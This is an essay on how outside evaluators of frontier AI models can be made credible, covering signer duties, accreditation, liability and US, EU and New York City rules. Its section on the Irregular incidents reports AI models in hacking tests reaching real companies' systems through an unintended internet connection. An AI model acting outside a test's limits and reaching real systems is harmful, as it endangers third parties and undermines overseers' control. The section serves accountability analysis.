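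A signer that learns of a mistake should publicly correct or withdraw its statement within a fixed time, such as ten working days. SC Media's commentary would also require an evaluator to notify every client whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault emerged in someone else's test. Clients could also ask the evaluator to check their past runs. These duties raise *p* by making the signer review its past work, and *L* by creating a public list of its errors. But a signer should lose much less by correcting a mistake voluntarily than by having somebody else expose it. Otherwise, it will have little reason to report the mistakes it finds.

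Signatures also need to expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Because the review gives that date, readers can see that its verdict applies to models from nearly four months before publication. A co-signature could lapse whenever the developer changes the weights, safeguards or tools, and after a year in any case. Renewal raises *p*, because whoever checks the new version may find an error in the old work.

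Civil liability raises *L* directly by letting people who were harmed claim damages from the signer. It is also the most disputed of these duties.

### The Irregular incidents

Starting in April 2026, AI models from several developers reached real companies' systems while taking hacking tests run with the evaluation firm Irregular. The tests were meant to be simulations with no internet connection.

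Irregular supplied the test environments. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was available unintentionally and that its engineers chose a fictional company name without noticing that it matched a real domain. The configuration was therefore Irregular's responsibility in the ordinary sense, but the developers relied on it without checking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says neither knew that the connection was live. Anthropic had written the instructions telling its models that they had no internet access. It concedes that either company could have tested the connections beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly, and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

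A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the cause as a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment", which puts more of the blame on Irregular. Neither company has published what they had agreed about internet access, so outsiders can't tell who misunderstood whom. A developer also has a reason to emphasize the configuration, since the alternative explanation is that its model behaved badly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked this back.

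Anthropic found the problem, not Irregular. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to begin searching its records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July. It stopped its hacking tests the same day and had identified all six runs involved by the next day. The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the records, but nobody had looked at them for about three months. In a separate case that summer, according to OpenAI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and its security monitoring caught them acting outside the test's limits within three days of its start.

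The public learned of the Irregular incidents in stages. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and Anthropic published its account on 30 July. OpenAI followed on 4 August, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had reported Meta's case by 7 August. Google confirmed its own case only on 18 September, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), although Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. Irregular says it timed its own post to respect its customers' disclosure processes, but this left the customers to decide when the public heard about the evaluator's mistake.

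The total number of incidents is still unclear. The Record reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular's later post gave no total either, The Record noted. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic reports three incidents in three different scenarios. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but the total can't be calculated without the number of simulations.

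Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs, made sure the affected parties were notified, added safeguards and promised a paper on safer testing. OpenAI said the partnership would continue and that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access and incident reporting. Anthropic promised stricter checks on its suppliers and was discussing a review by METR. None of the three mentions compensation or a penalty, or says whether the live connection affected any published score. A duty to correct would have required Irregular to answer that question for every client whose result relied on the affected environment.

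### How accreditation works

An accreditation body checks the organisations that do the checking. Most countries have one main body, such as UKAS in Britain or NATA in Australia, while the United States has several, including ANAB and IAS. Accreditation bodies assess one another through an international association, so that one country can rely on another's certificates. An AI evaluator would go through roughly these steps:

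1. It chooses an accreditation body and lists the exact tests and methods it wants covered, which IAS's *Testing Laboratory Accreditation FAQs* calls the scope.
2. It writes down its methods, training, records and complaints procedure, and works by them for a while.
3. Assessors read these documents, interview staff and watch them carry out tests.
4. The evaluator fixes any failings, and the accreditation body then decides whether to accredit it for the listed scope.
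5. The assessors return regularly. If standards slip, the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw its recognition.

Accreditation raises *p* through the return visits and *L* through the threat of public removal. UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026), updated weekly, names organisations that have lost their accreditation.

Three international standards could apply to AI evaluators.

| Standard | What the organisation does | What it requires on impartiality | Fit with AI evaluation |
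|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Performs specific tests | Resist commercial pressure; keep looking for threats to impartiality and deal with them. A company's own laboratory can qualify | Good for re-running a fixed test, weaker for open-ended attacks on a model |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines something and judges whether it meets requirements | The same, plus no pay that influences results, and a stated type of independence | Good for judging a result or safeguard against a written limit |
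| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifies that a product meets requirements | The certifier must be a third party, with an outside check on its impartiality | Poor while models change often and nobody agrees on the criteria |

The inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, is probably the closest to a co-signature. ISO (2026) defines inspection as examining an item and determining whether it meets requirements, which may come from a law, a standard or a contract. "At least 40 of 100 triggers extra safeguards" is such a requirement. The new edition appeared on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

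Several clauses of ISO/IEC 17020:2026 would have helped in the Irregular case. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) quotes a requirement that an inspection body with defective equipment examine the effect on its earlier inspections, and the clauses on technology extend to software and AI. The body must also assess its potential liabilities and hold enough insurance or reserves to cover them. The standard is less helpful to a signer on confidentiality, because it treats what the body learns as confidential unless the client has published it or agreed to its release. An accredited signer would still need a contract that allows it to publish.

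Accreditation doesn't guarantee independence either. The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 reduces the previous three types of independence to two, Type A and Type non-A, as European Accreditation explains. Only Type A means that the inspection body is a third party. In June 2026, ANAB (2026) accredited an inspection laboratory that belongs to the chip maker NVIDIA. The laboratory examines robots and other physical systems that companies build with NVIDIA's own safety platform, so NVIDIA has an interest in those systems doing well. ANAB mentions competence and impartiality in its announcement but doesn't give the type. Readers who see this accreditation should ask which type it is.

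Certification under ISO/IEC 17065 is stricter on this point. DIN, the German standards body, notes that the standard describes certification as a third-party activity, and the current edition (ISO, 2012) has a clause on a "mechanism for safeguarding impartiality". This is often a committee of outsiders who can alert the authorities if management ignores them. A new edition reached its final draft in 2026, according to EVS's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026).

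All three standards are written for work that someone already knows how to do properly. A laboratory can trace a measurement of lead in water back to the kilogram, but there is no reference unit for hacking ability. Laboratories also compare their results on identical samples, and AI evaluators could copy this by running the same public model through the same 200 tasks. Accreditation is also limited in scope, so a signer accredited for multiple-choice biology questions would have no recognised competence in agent tests. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe standardised training and accreditation for AI auditors as nascent. For now, a signer could follow the relevant clauses and say which it meets, without claiming to be accredited.

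### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a new nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could punish auditors by revoking their accreditation. The paper also proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and special endorsements, which might distinguish a hacking test from a biology test. A public register such as California's can identify auditors, but an oversight board would also inspect their work.

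The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its staff choose some of a firm's audits, go through the working papers and report what the firm missed.

The best evidence that inspecting auditors improves audits comes from US-listed companies with foreign auditors. Some governments let the PCAOB inspect those auditors and others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in 2016 and found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if the prospect of an inspection raises *p*.

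Other evidence is less encouraging. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that companies did not seem to use the board's reports to judge which auditors were better. One likely reason is that the board keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. In 2023, two decades after inspections began, the inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence for 46% of the audits they reviewed. They deliberately pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

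Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect, partly through a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty over this and a separate exam-cheating scandal. An AI board would recruit from the same small field as the evaluators it inspects, so it would need strict cooling-off periods.

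On balance, inspection seems to help, and an AI version would be worth trying. It would be cheaper because there are far fewer firms to inspect, but removing a bad firm would be harder if no other could take over its work. It doesn't have to wait for legislation. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies, donors and insurers pay for public assessments of auditors' quality. A university could start by back-checking ten signatures a year.

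### What TÜV Rheinland owed to patients

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received them before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP soon went out of business, so many of the women sued the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which had approved PIP's quality system for the European market.

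TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants. The claimants argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. TÜV Rheinland replied that European rules had not required it to look at them and that PIP had deceived it. PIP's founder admitted that he had told staff to hide the evidence before inspections.

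A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, took her claim for €40,000 as far as the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2017 the court held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also held that certifiers' work under the European rules is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines whether a careless certifier owes them damages.

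National courts reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In 2020, in a health insurer's case, it accepted that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court to examine what TÜV Rheinland had done. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court disagreed in 2015. The country's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's decision in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

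For a signer of AI evaluations, the most useful part of these rulings is the duty to follow up warning signs. If the developer's billing records show 160 runs but its logs contain only 100, signing without asking about the other 60 would be hard to defend. The contract should let the signer investigate further in such cases. EU rules have since changed to require certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

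The case also shows that civil liability can be slow and uncertain. The Paris ruling came 11 years after the fraud emerged, and an AI model would be long obsolete by then. TÜV Rheinland also had an official role under European law. A voluntary co-signer would have no such role, so a user who relied on its signature might find it harder to persuade a court that the signer owed them a duty.

### Liability and small evaluators

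Liability for harm caused by an AI system that has passed an evaluation is almost entirely unresolved, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI, argues that open-ended liability keeps evaluators out of the field. A nonprofit with $3 million that signs a result could not survive a $50 million claim, and the legal costs might ruin it even if it won. Heavy liability might leave the work to large consulting firms, which can pay damages but often have other business with developers.

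In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for ordinary negligence to everyone who might rely on their work, because it feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants could still be liable for fraud.

Losing some evaluators isn't always bad. More than 600 small firms stopped auditing US public companies in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that these firms were lower quality than those that stayed, and that their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. But DeFond and Lennox studied tighter regulation in general, not lawsuits. Hundreds of audit firms also remained, whereas if a few AI evaluators left, there might be nobody to check a biology test.

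Insurance lets a small evaluator accept a risk it could not bear alone and gives victims someone who can pay. Shea Brown, head of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, tells Fathom that he wants policies designed for this profession instead of general business cover. Insurance also makes liability a weaker deterrent, because the insurer bears most of the loss. The insurer can restore some of the deterrent by checking evaluators' methods and charging careless ones more, but Fathom says insurers have little basis for setting premiums until the law is clearer.

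Liability caps make the risk easier to price. Germany, for example, limits what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million, but removes the limit if the auditor acted deliberately. A cap of ten times a $200,000 fee would be $2 million, half the loss needed to make candour the more profitable choice in the back-check example. Lost business and accreditation would have to cost the signer the other $2 million.

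Another way to protect evaluators is to make them liable only for negligence or only for bad faith. A bad-faith rule gives them the most protection, but it would have excused TÜV Rheinland, whose alleged failing was carelessness. A negligence rule covers carelessness while protecting a signer that did competent work and was still wrong. But to apply it, judges need some idea of what competent work looks like, and AI evaluation has few agreed standards. As a partial answer, Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices, designed to avoid a gap in liability. Evaluators would then have a good reason to help write those practices down.

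It is probably best to make the signer liable for negligence up to a cap it can insure, with no cap for bad faith. The signer and developer can put this in their contract, along with a clause that bars the developer from offering to pay the signer's damages in exchange for a favourable result. But a cap in a contract limits only what the developer can claim. The signer would generally need legislation to limit claims by users and other outsiders.

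## What the law requires of outside evaluators

Legislation could settle much of what developers and signers now have to negotiate, including who may sign, what the signer may see and who may read the result. No American law in force yet appears to require frontier model developers to hire an outside evaluator. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate evaluators, Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028, and a more demanding federal bill is still in Congress. The European Union relies on a code that companies can choose to sign. New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since 2023, and its experience is the best evidence on how an AI audit mandate works in practice.

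### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise competent auditors, and AB 1405 makes auditors register. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes SB 813 as potentially the country's first state framework to support independent AI evaluators. Fathom sponsored the bill. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates the status of "independent verification organization" (IVO) for auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028, after hearing from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

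The agency must consider at least whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest, avoids depending on the assessed company for its operations or management, and reaches its conclusions without that company's control. An IVO may charge the company a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. Accenture could probably meet the condition on dependence despite its joint business with Anthropic, so whether it qualifies would depend largely on how strictly the agency treats conflicts of interest.

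The law gives an IVO no right of access, since a developer can decline to hire one. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature about itself, including its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. If it redacts anything, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the results of an audit. An IVO that misrepresents its work, keeps poor records or has a conflict that impairs its independence could lose its status.

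AB 1405 is more restrictive. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

It is unclear whether co-signing an evaluation result counts as a covered audit. An existing California law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer's framework requires extra safeguards at a score of 40, an auditor who checks whether the developer applied them is almost certainly conducting a covered audit. An evaluator who only rechecks the score is arguably checking a measurement rather than a control, and so may not be conducting one. The agency can adopt regulations that could settle the question. The law also defines an auditor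 as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so a researcher who tests a public model on their own initiative should not be covered.

The independence rules in AB 1405 are stronger than those in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work or take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Individual auditors may not discuss employment with the company during the audit, and anyone who, as an employee of the company, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. These rules would cover two of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, since an evaluator in job talks would have to end the talks or leave the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the company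 within 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. This makes sense for independence, because those rules are stricter in several respects. But apart from a general duty of competence, they do little to ensure that an accounting firm knows how to test a model.

The auditor must give the company a signed and dated report that covers the scope, the results and any material gaps in the access it received. The requirement to report gaps puts into law the practice of disclaiming what a signer couldn't check. But the report goes only to the company, and the public sees only the auditor's entry in the register. The auditor must keep its evidence for 10 years and may not punish employees who report violations. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register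 after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The requirement to use outside evaluators is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, rather than in the Act itself. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

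Signatories have to bring in independent external evaluators as well as running their own tests. A company can skip this step if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also do so if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because the field has only a few hundred full-time evaluators, this second exception could apply quite often, and a company might be more likely to qualify for it if it offers evaluators poor terms.

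The Code is more specific than California's laws about who is qualified. Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and proper information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. To count as independent, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and the company must not control how they reach their conclusions. SB 813 uses similar wording but omits "financial" and covers money in a separate clause.

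Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. They may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, which helps keep private tests out of training data. The evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office with the company's own report on the model, as far as confidentiality allows, but the public may see only a summary. Publication rules are better for researchers who test a model after its release. A company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it promises not to sue those who test in good faith and follow its disclosure policy.

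A company can't be fined for refusing to sign the Code, but if it refuses, it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes more duties on the larger ones. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large"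 developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The audit rules cover a developer only if it passes both financial thresholds. A company that had spent $5 billion and earned $40 million would not need an audit, however capable its model. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors nonetheless describes the targets as "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

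Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), every large developer would have to hire a third party once a year to audit whether it followed its own safety framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and payment couldn't depend on the findings. The bill doesn't define "financial interest". If the term covers only shares and loans, a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would not disqualify an auditor.

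The auditor would be entitled to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for its work, which is far more than California guarantees, but the developer could require it to read material on site and could restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor that can't take logs off site may be unable to re-score them with its own software or keep evidence to defend its conclusions. The lead auditor would sign the report, and the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

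Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed IVO. California uses the same name, but the federal version would have much more power. It would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to change the findings first. If officials thought the published version hid too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

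Two of the bill's provisions resemble the duties proposed earlier for signers. An IVO would have seven days to report after learning that its earlier approval was no longer valid. The Under Secretary could also order a back-check, in the form of a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model's use.

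The IVO must assess whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder than checking a score, because there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk. For example, an evaluator can't check an estimate of a model's benefits to the whole economy by re-running it, as it could with 100 hacking exercises. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

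The developer would still choose and pay its independent verification organisation (IVO). Licensing would limit the choice to organisations that had shown independence from the AI industry as a whole, which might well exclude Accenture. But a licence alone seems unlikely to make auditors candid, since Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they had to hold certificates.

Developers would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The section on IVOs prohibits them from knowingly misrepresenting material facts but sets no fine for doing so. The main penalty for an IVO would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

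IVOs would also have near-total immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO caused it through wilful misconduct. This goes well beyond a cap on damages for negligence, because it would protect even a very careless evaluator. Small evaluators could take on the work without risking financial ruin, but the threat of losing a licence would be nearly the only deterrent to careless work.

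The bill's future is uncertain. As introduced, it would prevent states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers, and Trahan's July summary lists Illinois's SB 315 among the bill's targets. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version in which more protective state laws would survive. The full text had not appeared by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

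*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the technology industry still wants one national standard because varying state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. Privacy advocate Alan Butler replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Even if the FRONTIER Act became law early in 2027, developers would have at least a year before their first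 audits were due.

### Voluntary promises

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and doesn't specify how to conduct an outside review, so a company that endorsed it could keep its promise by hiring a friendly consultant for a few hours. An evaluator whom a company turned away could complain publicly but could not sue. A joint statement backed by nearly 30 countries doesn't bind developers either, and would do so only if a government put its terms into law.

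The accord may still have some value, because a company that has publicly accepted outside auditors will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is unreasonable.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a poor one can keep using the tool, though the employer may still face a discrimination claim.

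The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. Like AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, the employment restriction doesn't cover past jobs, so an auditor who left the vendor a month before the audit could qualify if they hadn't worked on the tool. The rules require no training, licence or registration.

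Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give job applicants. The law applies only to tools that carry substantial weight in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider therefore can't tell whether it is breaking the law or doesn't have to comply.

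Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for spotting possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't apply to them, so the published audits may make the tools look fairer than they are.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

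The New York State comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department.

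This weak enforcement undermines a potentially large penalty. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe about $550,000. But if it has a 2% chance of being caught, the expected fine is about $11,000, which may be less than an audit costs.

Frontier developers would find it harder to claim that a law didn't apply to them, because there are few of them and the thresholds depend on revenue, spending and computing power. The problems with access and enforcement are more likely to recur. AB 1405 doesn't guarantee auditors access to data either, and it relies on people to report misconduct they may be unable to see.

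### The rules compared

| Instrument | Who must have an evaluation | Who may evaluate | Access | What the public sees | Penalties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors can seek state designation; no operational or management dependence | None guaranteed | No audit results required | Loss of designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors with no tie likely to impair independence | None guaranteed; report must list gaps | The register | Removal; referral to the Attorney General | From 1 January 2029 |
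| EU Code | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with exceptions | Qualified evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence | Adequate access, information and time | A summary at most | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Published July 2025; Act enforceable since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | All, yearly | Competent third parties; no financial interest either way | Everything reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Not law; first audits at least a year after enactment |
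| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | All, at least every six months | Licensed IVOs independent of the AI industry | Everything reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | The same; an IVO can lose its licence | Not law; starts at least a year after the first licence |
| New York City | Employers using covered hiring tools, yearly | Anyone impartial with no role in the tool and no job or significant financial interest during the audit | None guaranteed | Summary of results | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Enforced since July 2023 |
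| White House accord | Nobody, by law | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None | September 2026 |

### Whether mandates reward the minimum

The case for a mandate is that, under a voluntary system, the developers with the most to hide can refuse to be evaluated, and others can stop inviting evaluators who criticise them. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, told legislators that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing has no objective standards. It warned that a register without such standards would lead to uneven audits and "breed distrust".

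The Chamber has an interest in avoiding regulation, but its objection, though limited, is sound. If a law requires an audit without specifying what a good one involves, developers can buy a bad one. California has partly addressed this problem by requiring the state to publish criteria a year before registration becomes compulsory. But those criteria are for auditors who want IVO status, which isn't needed to register. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

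Better standards would not remove the incentive to do the minimum. Suppose one auditor charges $100,000 and has a 30% chance of finding and reporting a serious fault, while another charges $400,000 and has an 85% chance. If both satisfy the law, a developer that wants only to comply will choose the first. A developer that would have paid for the better audit to win readers' trust might also switch if readers began to treat all compliant audits as equally good. Nobody has measured whether this happens in AI, but it would be consistent with the low trust in Gujarat's compulsory audits.

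The legal benefit of passing an audit also affects how thorough an audit developers want. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an early version of the bill, which would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care if someone sued over an injury or property damage. Even a weak certificate would have been valuable. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in court but doesn't decide the case. The injured person can argue that the audit was superficial, so developers have some reason to pay for a thorough one.

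According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, another draft included an audit based on an "advanced safety standard" as well as an audit of legal compliance. Publicly distinguishing the two could have rewarded developers who did more than the law required. Legislators removed the first kind, and the final definition covers only audits of what is necessary to comply with state law.

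The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit tests whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer that promises little will find it easy to pass. Federal minimum requirements for frameworks would limit this problem, and the assessment of very large developers would also cover whether the framework was good enough.

Mandates are still worth having, because voluntary evaluation leaves out the developers that most need it. But a law that only requires an audit is likely to produce many cheap ones. The FRONTIER Act's rules for very large developers come closest to a good design, since they guarantee access, require publication and let the government check the evaluator's work. Their main flaw is that the developer picks its own IVO. Congress could fix this by having the Under Secretary assign one from the licensed pool and setting a fee that covers the work, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

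## How a smaller developer can obtain a credible signature

The FRONTIER Act would cover only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so a developer with 30 employees has to arrange a signature for itself. Even the lowest AI Assurance Level costs at least $300,000, which is about a month's pay for the whole company if its staff average $120,000 a year. Experienced evaluators are scarce and have little reason to spend weeks on a model few people have heard of. Small developers also often fine-tune a model that another company built, so they can't answer a signer's questions about the original training data.

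But being small also makes an honest signature easier to get. Suppose the business at stake in the candour model is one repeat job worth $15,000, and the other figures are the same as in the first example. Signing honestly is then more profitable as long as a false signature would cost the signer more than $120,000, instead of $16 million. This advantage disappears if the signer gets most of its income from small clients and becomes known among them as lenient, because the business at stake is then all of their fees. A small developer should therefore prefer a signer that earns most of its income elsewhere.

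If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can re-run the test for as long as the files exist, which raises the chance that someone exposes a false signature. The signer can also fine-tune the model and study its activations without negotiating for the access that frontier companies are reluctant to give.

### Benchmark operators

The cheapest signature may come from an organisation that already runs a benchmark. The organisation uses its own procedure for every model, so the developer can't pick a harness or scoring rule that favours its model.

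The nonprofit ARC Prize tests models on puzzles and simple games that ordinary people can solve. A company that sells access to its model qualifies for the Verified Leaderboard only if it takes in more than $10 million a month, which excludes nearly every small firm. ARC Prize reasons, perhaps correctly, that commercial pressure discourages companies above that threshold from building a model that does well only on the benchmark.

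A small developer can still qualify if it publishes its whole system and not just the weights. It first posts its result on the Community Leaderboard, where ARC Prize gives submissions a light review but doesn't normally verify them. ARC Prize's board then selects exceptional entries for verification, consulting a panel of academics when it needs a second opinion. A selected system must run from a single notebook in under 12 hours and for no more than $10,000. ARC Prize reviews the code and runs it on tasks the public can't see. It accepts the resulting score if it is within a set margin of the score on the public tasks: 10 percentage points for the first version of the benchmark, 3 for the second and 15 for the third. It reimburses up to $2,500 for each new verified high score.

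ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it discloses its donors and doesn't delay results at their request. Staff and board members who have shares in a developer, or a past or pending job there, take no part in decisions about testing it. This rule covers the job talks that AEF-1's checklist missed. However, a verified score comes from a single run and measures only how well a system solves these puzzles, so a school couldn't use it to judge whether a chemistry tutor gets chemistry right.

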